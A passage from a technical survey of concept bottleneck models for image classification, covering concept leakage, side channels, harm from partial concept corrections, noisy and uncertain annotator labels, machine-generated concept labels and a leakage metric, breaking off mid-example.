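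Training on pictures that recombine attributes addresses the cause. As Raman and colleagues included more combinations of concepts in training, a concept's score varied less between pictures in which its true value was the same. The synthetic birds show that a generator can produce combinations nobody could photograph, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The process is wasteful, since Bader and colleagues planned about 740,000 pictures, 500 for each of 1,485 combinations, and kept 38,400. They built the collection for testing, so it is still unclear how much it would help as training data.

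People could also give feedback on a concept's explanation. A reviewer who sees the "leg colour" map highlight the breast could mark the breast as irrelevant, and training could then penalise the model for using it. This would take far less work than outlining every part, because reviewers would mark only the mistakes they find. But flaws in the maps would make the feedback less reliable, and a model could learn to produce better maps without using better evidence.

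The filter grouping of Huang, Lai and Yue needs no feedback or locations. They sort a layer's filters into 16 groups by how similarly they respond, then calculate two quantities. Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group favour the same concept. A filter whose correlation is 0.3 with its group's main concept and 0.6 with another concept contributes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 to the average. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. The concept integrity score combines the two:

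integrity = √(coherence × coverage)

Their training penalty makes filters within a group more alike and filters in different groups less alike. On birds, it raised the integrity score from 0.50 to 0.62, while concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. The researchers then masked the backgrounds of the pictures and measured how much of its accuracy on the task each model lost:

| Collection | Ordinary bottleneck | With filter grouping |
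|---|---|---|
| Birds | 44.9% | 41.5% |
| Animals | 40.0% | 28.6% |
| Faces | 41.3% | 30.4% |

The main comparison uses a single training run for each model and collection, so some of these differences, especially the small one on birds, may be due to chance. The integrity score measures relevance by correlation with the concept labels. A filter that recognises crows also correlates with "black legs", so a group of such filters could score well without responding to legs. Huang, Lai and Yue acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee the right visual evidence. A test that masks the background would also miss a model that infers leg colour from the breast.

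The method may still reduce the amount of labelling needed. With 10% of the concept labels for birds, the model with grouped filters kept 92% of the task accuracy it had with all the labels, compared with 16% for the ordinary bottleneck. A design that represents concepts by vectors kept 86% without grouping, so most of the advantage over the ordinary bottleneck doesn't require grouping. These results also come from single runs.

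### When evidence from elsewhere is legitimate

A birdwatcher will say that a crow in tall grass has black legs even though the grass hides them. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) notes that people routinely use relationships between concepts in this way, and presents an algorithm that uses them to make concept interventions more accurate. Raman and colleagues accept that a model has to infer the colour of a bird's tail from other parts, such as the chest, when the tail is hidden. But they reject this as a general defence of relying on other parts, because a score based on correlations no longer shows whether the concept itself is present.

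Inferring a concept from other parts is reasonable for someone who only wants its most likely value, as long as the correlation holds. Suppose 99% of the birds in a species have black legs and 1% have yellow ones. A detector that recognises the species and reports black legs is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every yellow-legged bird, even when the legs are clearly visible. A report on leg colour would be most informative for those birds. In a region where 40% of the species have yellow legs, the same detector would be right only 60% of the time. A model that infers bone spurs from narrowed joints would also make more errors at a hospital where patients more often have one without the other.

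Inferred concepts distort explanations even when the correlation holds. If a model infers that a bird has black legs because it looks like a crow, the explanation "it is a crow because it has black legs" is circular. In the simplified arthritis formula given earlier, one step of joint narrowing adds 0.5 to the grade and one step of bone spur adds 0.4. If the spur score copies the narrowing score, one step of narrowing adds 0.9, although the x-ray contains only one piece of evidence.

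A model could avoid some of this confusion by outputting "black legs, visible" separately from "black legs, inferred from the species". The bird dataset already records which parts are visible in each photograph, so training a model to make this distinction would need little new annotation.

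## When the labelled concepts are not enough for the task

A model can detect every labelled concept from the right part of the picture and still lack something it needs for the answer. A concept set is incomplete for a task if the input contains information about the answer that the true concept values don't. With X for the input, C for the true concepts and Y for the answer, the set is incomplete if

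I(Y; X | C) > 0

This quantity is the information the input still provides about the answer once the concepts are known. Some researchers use a looser condition, where a set of concepts is incomplete if it leaves any uncertainty about the answer. The two conditions differ when the answers are noisy. If two radiologists would grade the same knee differently, some uncertainty remains that no further concept could remove.

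### What missing concepts cost

The accuracy lost when concepts are insufficient is easy to calculate for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the classes with eight concepts, such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values. The concepts divide the ten classes into six groups, so a model given only the true concept values can get at most one class per group right, or 60% of the pictures.

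| Model | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | 60% | – |
| Hard bottleneck (autoregressive) | 52% | 99% |
| Bottleneck with restricted connections | 57% | 99% |
| Soft bottleneck | 91% | 97% |
| Restricted connections plus side channel | 92% | 99% |
| Ordinary network | 93% | – |

The soft bottleneck's accuracy is 31 percentage points above the ceiling, so its "tops" scores must also encode the difference between shirts and T-shirts. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concept values, accuracy fell to about 60%, because the corrections overwrote this extra information. In the restricted model, each class receives only the concepts that describe it. When the researchers let every concept feed every class again and treated the concepts as independent, accuracy went back up to 90%. A builder with this concept set therefore has to accept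 about 60% accuracy, let the concept scores carry the missing information, or add a separate path for it.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the same pressure by deleting concepts from two standard collections. They kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of 85 concepts for animals. The table shows the accuracy of the answers in per cent:

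| Model | Birds, 112 | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head given the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Bottleneck with side channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

On the animals, the two flexible designs score far above the 76.2% that a linear head can reach from the nine true concepts, so they must use information that those concepts lack. On the birds, a linear head could reach 84.9% from the 22 true concepts, but the hard bottleneck reaches only 47.9%, so most of its errors come from mispredicted concepts. Correct concepts can outweigh a mistake when there are 112 overlapping ones, but they are less able to when there are only 22. The side channel's 20-point gain on the birds may therefore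 come partly from compensating for wrong concept values, which becomes a problem when someone corrects those values.

### Ways to carry the missing information

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes most of the flexible designs with one scheme. A second predictor computes a side channel from the input, and the task head uses both the side channel and the labelled concepts.

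In a hybrid model, the side channel is a set of unlabelled units in the same layer as the concept scores. The loss for the answer trains these units, but the concept loss does not. A residual path instead adds its output to the prediction made from the concepts. If the concepts give a knee an arthritis grade of 1.6 and the residual path adds 0.7, the model reports 2.3, of which the concepts explain only 1.6. In a third design, the head holds a list of readable logical rules and the side channel selects one to apply. A person can follow the rule but can't tell why the model chose it.

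Concept embedding models carry the extra information under the labelled names. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score p:

vector = p × present + (1 − p) × absent

Suppose that for one T-shirt the "present" vector for "tops" is (1.0, 0.3), the "absent" vector is (−1.0, 0.2) and the score is 0.8. The head then receives (0.6, 0.28). If a person confirms that the garment is a top, the score becomes 1 and the head receives (1.0, 0.3). The network computes new vectors for each picture, so the second number could be about 0.3 for T-shirts and 0.9 for shirts, and the correction would preserve that difference, which would be lost if the head received only a single corrected score for "tops".

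A head may still fail to use information that its vectors contain. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with their cartoon robots, using concepts that named only six of ten foot shapes. The other four shapes appeared on 40% of the test robots and never in training. With every listed concept corrected, a standard bottleneck model classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the rest. The concept embeddings contained the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with the new feet distinguished pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar feet were only 30–90% accurate on the new ones. The embeddings represented the new feet in a form that a head trained on the familiar ones could not reliably use. Even with perfect corrections, the model did no better than an ordinary network.

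### The argument for benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, disputes most researchers' view that leakage is a fault to remove. It starts from the claim that incomplete concept sets are normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Language models can easily propose concepts, but bottleneck models built on their lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that those lists are incomplete too. If users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, some information beyond the true concept values has to reach the head.

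Espinosa Zarlenga et al. call this leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They divide each concept's representation into the part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means all concepts except i.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain nearly everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
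- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where Ĉ₋ᵢ is the representation of the other concepts. The part that a correction changes is about as informative as the true concept.

In the clothing example, sufficiency means that the remainders contain enough information to distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt. Localisation means that everything "tops" contributes to the answer is in the part a person can correct, so the head has no second copy to use.

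To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the answer after all concepts have their true values. The proof that this works is short. Assume that a full correction leaves the head with exactly C and R, and that the head is flexible enough to make the best possible use of them. The lowest loss it can reach is then the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

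H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix the first term on the right, so the loss can fall only if the second term rises, and that term is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. As the weight on the new loss grows, this method approaches independent training, in which the head learns only from true labels.

No such proof exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. If the true value of "tops" is always available in one place during training, storing a second copy elsewhere makes the solution more complex. One experiment supports this indirectly. In some training passes, 22 units of an otherwise ordinary bird network were overwritten with true concept values, but no loss compared those units with the labels. After training, the units predicted their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, and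 correcting them improved the network's answers.

The main experiment used 22 bird concepts and a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units, and compared it with an independently trained bottleneck:

| | Hybrid with the new loss | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept detection (AUROC) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid model also remained more accurate as concepts were corrected. Without the new loss, corrections had little effect on several designs with extra capacity on the 22-concept task, although they did affect the same designs when all 112 concepts were available. Marcou and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the number of unlabelled units. With 20 units, correcting concepts improved their model with or without the new loss, but with 500 units and no such loss, corrections barely changed its accuracy.

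These results refute the strong claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. But the sufficiency condition favours any information that predicts the answer in the training data, including shortcuts. If blurred x-rays come mainly from a hospital with sicker patients, a side channel that recognises the blur comes closer to sufficiency than one that ignores it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this is a legitimate worry but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. A strict bottleneck at least limits the routes by which shortcuts can affect the answer. Unlabelled units can also memorise the training pictures. On a collection with 717 types of scene and about 20 pictures of each, they had to be switched off at random 75% of the time during training to prevent this.

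### When a correct value makes the answer worse

Suppose the correct answer to a task is c + u, where c is a labelled concept and u is not labelled. For one picture, c = 1 and u = 0, so the correct answer is 1. The extractor wrongly predicts c as 0, but the side channel has learned to make up the difference and contributes 1. The head adds the two and gets 0 + 1 = 1, which is right. If a person then corrects c to 1, the model's answer becomes 1 + 1 = 2, which is wrong.

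Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because its loss depends only on the sum. Training on corrected concepts helps, but it can't satisfy both cases here. If s is the side channel's contribution and λ the weight on the corrected case, training on this picture minimises

(0 + s − 1)² + λ(1 + s − 1)²

The minimum is at s = 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model outputs 0.5 before the correction and 1.5 after it. With λ = 9, it outputs 1.1 after the correction, but only 0.1 before. No fixed value of s makes both outputs correct.

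Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this kind of failure. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors, so the paper is partly a revision of the earlier position. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

with the side channel held fixed. A positive value means that true information made the model worse on average. They distinguish endpoint harm, which remains after someone has corrected every concept, from partial harm, which occurs when some concepts are still uncorrected. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few people will check 50 concepts.

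Their theorem is that benign leakage, as defined above, does not limit this harm. For any allowed shortfall in sufficiency, however small, and any amount of harm, there is a case with exact localisation in which correcting the concept does more harm than that.

The proof builds such a case. Let c and u be independent coin flips, let the answer be c + 11u, and let the extractor get c wrong 1% of the time. The side channel stores whether u differs from the *predicted* c, and the head recovers u by comparing this with the value of c it receives. Before any correction, the head always recovers u, and the answer is off by 1 whenever c is wrong, so the average squared error is 0.01. Correcting c removes that error, but the side channel was encoded with the wrong c, so the head now gets u wrong. The answer is then off by 11, which raises the average squared error to 1.21. The side channel falls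 short of sufficiency by only about 0.08 bits out of 1.

The head in this example is essentially the best one for the uncorrected data, so poor training does not explain the harm. But the result has limits. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that no property of the representation can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the head. The example also falls slightly short of sufficiency, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens when both conditions hold exactly. Training on fully corrected concepts would push this particular side channel towards storing u directly, which would remove the harm. Experiments would have to measure how much harm remains after such training.

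Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on artificial data with five labelled concepts and up to 15 unlabelled ones. They checked all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders of correcting them. In models trained with neither the loss on fully corrected concepts nor the new penalty described below, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. When the answer depended more on the unlabelled concepts, endpoint harm was greater and more orders were harmful, but the size of the worst partial harm showed no such relationship.

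They then built 80 sets of 50 bird concepts each and tested 512 random orders of correction. In models without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. In models trained on fully corrected concepts, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point during correction. As before, sets that left more uncertainty about the species went with more harm, and this time that included more harm from partial correction.

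Their remedy is a penalty on harmful steps. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct and one more to add, and penalise any increase in the loss:

penalty = max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

The penalty can change the side channel and the head but not the concept predictions, so training can't lower the penalty by making those predictions less accurate. Combined with the loss on fully corrected concepts, the penalty reduced the average worst partial harm on birds from 0.0054 to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% with every kind of training.

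The percentages make the problem on birds look larger than it is. The researchers counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate point. An increase of 0.0054 means the probability given to the right species fell by about half a per cent in relative terms, averaged over the test pictures, though it may have fallen much more for some pictures. Some of the harm may come from bad corrections, because the "true" values were the noisy original labels for each photograph, but wrong labels can't explain the harm in the artificial data.

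A model can also avoid the penalty without benefiting from corrections. In the c + u example, a side channel that contributes 0.5 incurs no penalty, because the answer is off by 0.5 both before and after the correction. Training still requires the other losses to make corrections useful.

Marcou and colleagues take a different approach and let the side channel change when a person corrects a concept. Their model treats concept scores and unlabelled units as jointly uncertain quantities and learns how they vary together for each input. For one concept and one unit, the update is

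new side value = old side value + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected value − predicted value)

If the side channel tends to be too high by exactly as much as the concept is too low, the ratio is −1. In the c + u example, correcting c from 0 to 1 then changes the side value from 1 to 0, and the answer stays at 1. The full model was more than 90% accurate with all 22 bird concepts corrected, and it did better than concept embeddings when only a few concepts were corrected. The method depends on learning the right covariance, and the researchers caution that the learned link between concepts and side channel may be too weak to change much. The theorem on harm assumes a fixed side channel, so it doesn't cover their model.

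### What a reader of the concepts can reconstruct

A model that responds well to corrections may still base much of its answer on information that nobody can interpret. In an extreme example from Debot and Marra, one unlabelled unit contains the answer and a linear head copies it, so the head explains nothing even though it is perfectly transparent.

They propose measuring dependence on the side channel directly. Each model predicts each answer twice, once normally and once with the side channel's values drawn from the training data as a whole, so that they carry no information about the current input. The sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low on two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of handwritten digits to add up. Some depended on the side channel even for the digits, where the concepts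 determine the answer and the head was flexible enough to compute it.

A model may need a side channel even when its concept set is complete. For example, if the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, the concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can compute it. A model with a linear head will use the side channel to store combinations of the concepts. Choosing a linear head for readability may therefore make the model depend more on information in the side channel that people can't read.

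Penalising disagreement between the two sets of predictions reduced this dependence, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In deciding whether a face is young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". On the digits, reducing the dependence made models with linear heads less accurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga offers evidence that a well-trained hybrid model uses concepts much as a strict one does. For each bird species, the five largest weights in the hybrid model's head included, on average, 4.31 of the five largest in the independent bottleneck. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds, and only 2.01 for a hybrid model without the new loss. But the comparison covers only the largest weights, and many small contributions from the hybrid model's 500 unlabelled units could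 together outweigh them. The hybrid model is also much more accurate than the strict one, which suggests that the side channel often changes the answer. The independence score would measure how often.

It has a stronger point, that an incomplete concept set also prevents a strict model from fully explaining its answers. In the clothing example, a strict model can't explain why a picture shows a shirt and not a T-shirt, so its explanation is incomplete as an account of clothing. But its choice doesn't depend on anything hidden. If its concepts are free of leakage, a reader who knows them and the head can reproduce every answer, including the arbitrary ones. A hybrid model's choice does depend on something the reader can't see, so its explanation is incomplete as an account of the model itself.

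Leaving out concepts can still make a strict model's explanations misleading. Suppose nobody labels joint narrowing in the arthritis example, and it tends to increase by 0.8 steps for each step of bone spur. If the correct weights are 0.4 for bone spur and 0.5 for narrowing, a head trained without narrowing will give bone spur a weight of about 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A radiologist could still recompute every grade, but would think that spurs matter twice as much as they do, and correcting a falsely detected spur would lower the grade by too much. A side channel that carried the narrowing could keep the weight on bone spur at 0.4, which would make the model more opaque but more accurate about how much spurs matter.

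The choice therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to justify or contest a decision needs to know everything that went into it, so the strict model suits them better, even if it is less accurate. A doctor who mainly wants a good answer and a way to correct it may prefer a model with a side channel, provided someone has tested partial corrections.

A side channel is also easier to accept if it affects only the cases that need it. Kalampalikis and colleagues switched theirs off at random during training so that the model would learn to rely on the concepts first. On pictures of clothes, the side channel's output was almost constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, and varied for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which they don't. A model could give its answer for each picture with and without the side channel. The labelled concepts are enough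 to reach the answer unless the two differ, in which case the user knows that information outside those concepts decided it.

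## Who or what supplies the labels

A region mask, a leakage penalty or a side channel can at best make a concept match its labels. If the people who supplied the labels and the people who read the explanations mean different things by "red belly", the explanations will mislead readers even when the concept matches its labels perfectly.

Many labels are also wrong. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, cite an audit that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They expect concept labels to be worse, since a single picture may need a hundred of them. Training can add more errors. Builders often crop pictures at random for variety, and a crop that cuts off a bird's belly keeps the label "white underparts".

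### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Labels flipped | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Animals: concepts | Animals: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 74.3 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
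| 20% | 91.6 | 50.4 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

Most of the labels for the bird concepts are "absent", so a detector that always answered "absent" would already have high accuracy. The drop of 11 percentage points is therefore more serious than it seems, because it removes much of the advantage that the trained detectors had over such a guess.

The flips were equally likely for every concept, but about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. At the highest noise level, these concepts were only 40% accurate, while the rest were still 98.6% accurate. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer all belonged to this less accurate group.

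Correcting the concepts afterwards did not repair the model. With every concept set to its true value, the model trained on clean labels classified 99.8% of the birds correctly, while the one trained with 40% noise classified 53.1% correctly. The head had also learned the wrong weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, features the bird does have, such as a grey back, had lost most of their influence.

Park and colleagues recommend sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. With 20% label noise, it raised accuracy at classifying bird species from 50.4% to 54.2%. The gain was slightly larger with clean labels, so little of the benefit seems specific to noise.

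Penaloza and colleagues change the concept loss instead. Their model draws a value for each concept from its own predicted probabilities and learns from the label only if the two differ. If the model gives the labelled value a probability p, the ordinary loss pushes the score towards the label with a strength of 1 − p, while the new loss pushes with an average strength of (1 − p)². They prove that wrong labels distort the new loss's updates less. But the proof relies only on these updates being smaller, which halving the ordinary loss would also achieve. When the model rightly gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1, the average push towards that label falls only from 0.9 to 0.81.

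The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In one, the researchers flipped 10% of the bird labels that annotators had been most confident about, rising to 40% of those they had been least confident about:

| Loss | Species, original labels | Species, added noise | Concepts (AUROC), original | Concepts (AUROC), added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.937 | 0.876 |
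| New | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0.952 | 0.913 |

The new loss also gave more sensible scores when a concept was not visible. When a bird's belly was covered, a model trained with the ordinary loss predicted with near certainty that the underparts were not white, while one trained with the new loss gave a probability of 0.53.

In both rows, the noise harmed the answers less than the concepts. These models were trained jointly, so the species labels could compensate for bad concept labels by shaping the scores directly. This keeps the answers accurate but encourages leakage.

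Random errors are also easier to overcome than systematic ones. If annotators miss a fifth of all red bellies at random, a detector trained on enough examples will give red bellies a score of about 0.8 and others a score near 0, so thresholding still classifies every belly correctly. But if annotators call every reddish-brown belly red, the labels are consistent and the held-out labels contain the same mistake, so concept accuracy can reach 100%. The model has then learned a wider meaning of "red" than its readers have in mind, and training that resists random noise can't detect this.

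### What a yes or no leaves out

Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. If six out of ten people call a belly red, a majority vote records a 1 and discards the disagreement. A label of 0.6 would keep it, and the usual concept loss can use such a label without change.

The annotators of the bird photographs recorded how sure they were by marking answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found these marks hard to use because nobody knows what number "probably" stands for. Each mark also covers a whole group of concepts, such as all the beak shapes. An annotator may be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-like or pointed. The right values might then be 70% dagger-like, 30% pointed and 0% rounded, but spreading the doubt over every shape would wrongly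 make "rounded" seem possible. When the researchers used the marked answers as corrections to a trained model, the number they chose for each mark and the way they spread the doubt both affected how much the corrections helped, sometimes dramatically.

They therefore collected more precise labels. For each of two photographs, 89 online workers went through all 28 groups of bird attributes, selected the plausible values and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities.

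On average, annotators gave unlikely values too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common uncertain answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by considering only a few options and rounding up when they are nearly sure. Most annotators were reasonably well calibrated (their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right), but a few were very poorly calibrated. The researchers judged answers against the average of the original labels for each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird. The photographs were also harder than average, because the researchers' models had repeatedly misclassified about half of them.

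Using these answers as corrections sometimes made a wrong prediction right and sometimes made a right one wrong. Models trained on yes/no labels performed poorly even with mild simulated uncertainty, probably because their heads had rarely received values such as 0.7. Training on uncertain labels helped, but very vague labels made the models worse.

An "uncertain" label can itself be ambiguous. CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, marks some findings as uncertain, but the mark doesn't show whether the doctor was unsure or the doubt arose when the labels were extracted.

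### Words that readers and annotators use differently

A label can be certain and correct and still mean nothing to the reader. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which means located within the layer of cells that lines a surface. A doctor may need the word to understand a diagnosis, while a patient may find it meaningless. The patient will notice that they don't understand it, but a familiar word that the annotators used in an unfamiliar way is more dangerous. Users can easily miss the difference in meaning because labels usually come from existing collections that they had no part in making.

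A likely example in the bird vocabulary is the word "buff", a pale yellowish brown, which appears in 13 of the 112 concepts. The workers recruited by Collins and colleagues rarely chose it, even when it was the right word. A model's prediction of "buff throat" may match its label even though most readers would call the colour brown or yellow.

User studies of concept bottleneck models have mostly measured whether concepts help people decide, which is weak evidence of whether people understand the concepts as the annotators did. In their studies of emails and sparrows, Bogani and colleagues renamed some of the original features to make them less ambiguous. Participants still overrode correct concept values more often for emails than for sparrows, as one would expect if people agree less about "time pressure" in an email than about a striped chest.

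But someone who changes a concept may not disagree with it. In the study by Furby and colleagues, only about half of the experts' changes corrected errors. The rest altered concepts that the model already had right, which the researchers interpret as attempts to see how it would respond. Non-experts working with accurate models mostly made changes of this second kind. To learn how people understand a concept, researchers would have to ask them to label the same examples as the annotators, or at least ask why they made each change.

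### Asking for fewer labels

Labelling every bird photograph separately would take about 1.3 million yes/no judgements, and asking for probabilities takes people substantially longer than asking for a yes or no. One way to save effort is to ask only about the concepts the model is least sure of. A common measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which for a score of p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

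A person would check a concept with a score of 0.5 (entropy 1 bit) before one with a score of 0.9 (0.47 bits) or 0.99 (0.08 bits). Park and colleagues use this order for corrections after training, because the concepts most damaged by noisy labels also tend to have uncertain scores. Penaloza and colleagues also correct the most uncertain concepts first. On birds and faces, models trained with their loss gave better results after corrections than models trained with the ordinary loss. On animals, the ordinary-loss models overtook theirs after roughly 8 to 15 corrections.

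This strategy can't find confident mistakes. A detector that infers crown colour from the species will predict with high confidence that a blue jay with a yellow crown has a blue one, so nobody will be asked to check it. The strategy can also waste questions on parts of the bird that the person can't see either. Collins and colleagues argue that the choice of question should depend on the person's uncertainty as well as the model's, and that models should learn when not to rely on a correction.

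Corrections made during normal use could also become new training labels. Penaloza and colleagues simulated this by training a model on a quarter of the bird photographs, then updating it with only the concept labels from the rest. With their basic loss, the model did worse when it received more of these labels. They suspect the extractor's scores had drifted from those the head was trained on. Keeping the new predictions close to the old ones reduced the problem. In real use, exploratory changes like those in the study by Furby and colleagues would enter the data as false labels, so an interface would need separate buttons for "this is wrong" and "what if?".

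### Labels from other models

Another way to reduce the cost is to let a model do the labelling. "Label-free" bottleneck models do this, so they are free only of human labels. Many of them use CLIP's shared space for images and text. The label for "yellow crown" is then the cosine similarity between the picture's list of numbers v and the phrase's list t:

c = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The original label-free model, LF-CBM, trains a concept extractor to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores between images and concept descriptions. Another design, LaBo, passes these scores directly to the task head, so it must run CLIP on every new image.

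Vision-language-guided models, such as VLG-CBM, instead use Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws a box around each matching part of the picture. The builder discards boxes with low confidence and records the concept as present if any remain. The builder can also train the extractor on parts cut out using the boxes, so that it relies less on the background. A third option is to ask a language model that accepts images whether each concept is present.

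A language model often writes the list of concepts too, by describing features that would help identify each class. The published lists for birds include "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, as well as "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". The lists are also long, with 370 concepts for LF-CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo.

Long lists of detected concepts can be hard to use even when every word makes sense. *Clarity* (2026) compares two methods on a picture of chaparral, a kind of scrubland. Annotators had marked 13 concepts as present. A method based on a vision-language model selected 54 concepts, of which 11 were correct, while the other method selected 20, of which 10 were correct. This is a single picture, but a reader of the first explanation would have to find the 11 correct concepts among 43 wrong ones.

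### Comparing machine labels with human ones

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the two kinds of label directly. They gave every model the vocabulary of the human annotations, so that each machine label had a known correct value. The study used three collections:

- **Shapes:** computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for the colours of the floor, wall and object and the object's size and shape. The task is to tell whether the object is a red pill.
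- **Faces:** photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "bangs" and "wearing lipstick". The task is to predict the person's recorded gender.
- **Birds:** the usual photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species.

The researchers first measured the labels themselves. Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of concepts truly present that it finds. The table gives precision followed by recall:

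| Labeller | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (a language model with image input) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP had some help, because the researchers used human labels to convert its similarities into yes/no answers.

The simplest pictures had the worst labels. Debole and colleagues suspect this is because the generated scenes look too different from the photographs these models learned from. The vocabulary probably contributed too. Its eight sizes, from "miniscule" through "slightly big" to "enormous", have a clear meaning only in comparison with the rest of the collection, so a person who saw only one picture couldn't reliably choose between them either.

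The high scores on birds may overstate how well the models recognise features in the images. An earlier version of the study, by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) under the same title, shows that the question put to LLaVA begins by naming the class in the picture. If the human labels are the usual ones, which describe the species, a model can answer many questions correctly from the class name alone. Grounding DINO's recall of 0.90 is also surprisingly high for a detector that has to find each feature, because species-level labels assign a leg colour even to birds whose legs are out of sight.

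Telling the labeller the class is more harmful on faces, where the class is the person's gender. If the labeller knows that a picture shows a man, it can use this to answer questions about lipstick or a moustache, and the labels then contain the answer to the task before training begins.

### Measuring the leak with LEAK

The researchers next trained bottleneck models on the machine labels and compared them with a model trained on human labels. To measure leakage, they introduced a score called LEAK, which compares how well true and predicted concepts can support the answer:

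1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the answer from the true value of the first concept, and another to predict it from the model's score for that concept.
3. Record how much higher the second classifier's F1 is, counting a negative difference as 0.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, then the first three, and so on.

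With F_true(ℓ) and F_pred(ℓ) for the two F1 scores using the first ℓ concepts, the measure can be written as

LEAK = Σ max(F_pred(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ), 0) / Σ (1 − F_true(ℓ))

where both sums run over ℓ. The denominator is the most that the predicted concepts could gain over the true ones. For a model with three concepts, the calculation might look like this:

| Concepts used | F1, true values | F1, predicted scores | Counted gain | Possible gain |
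|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |

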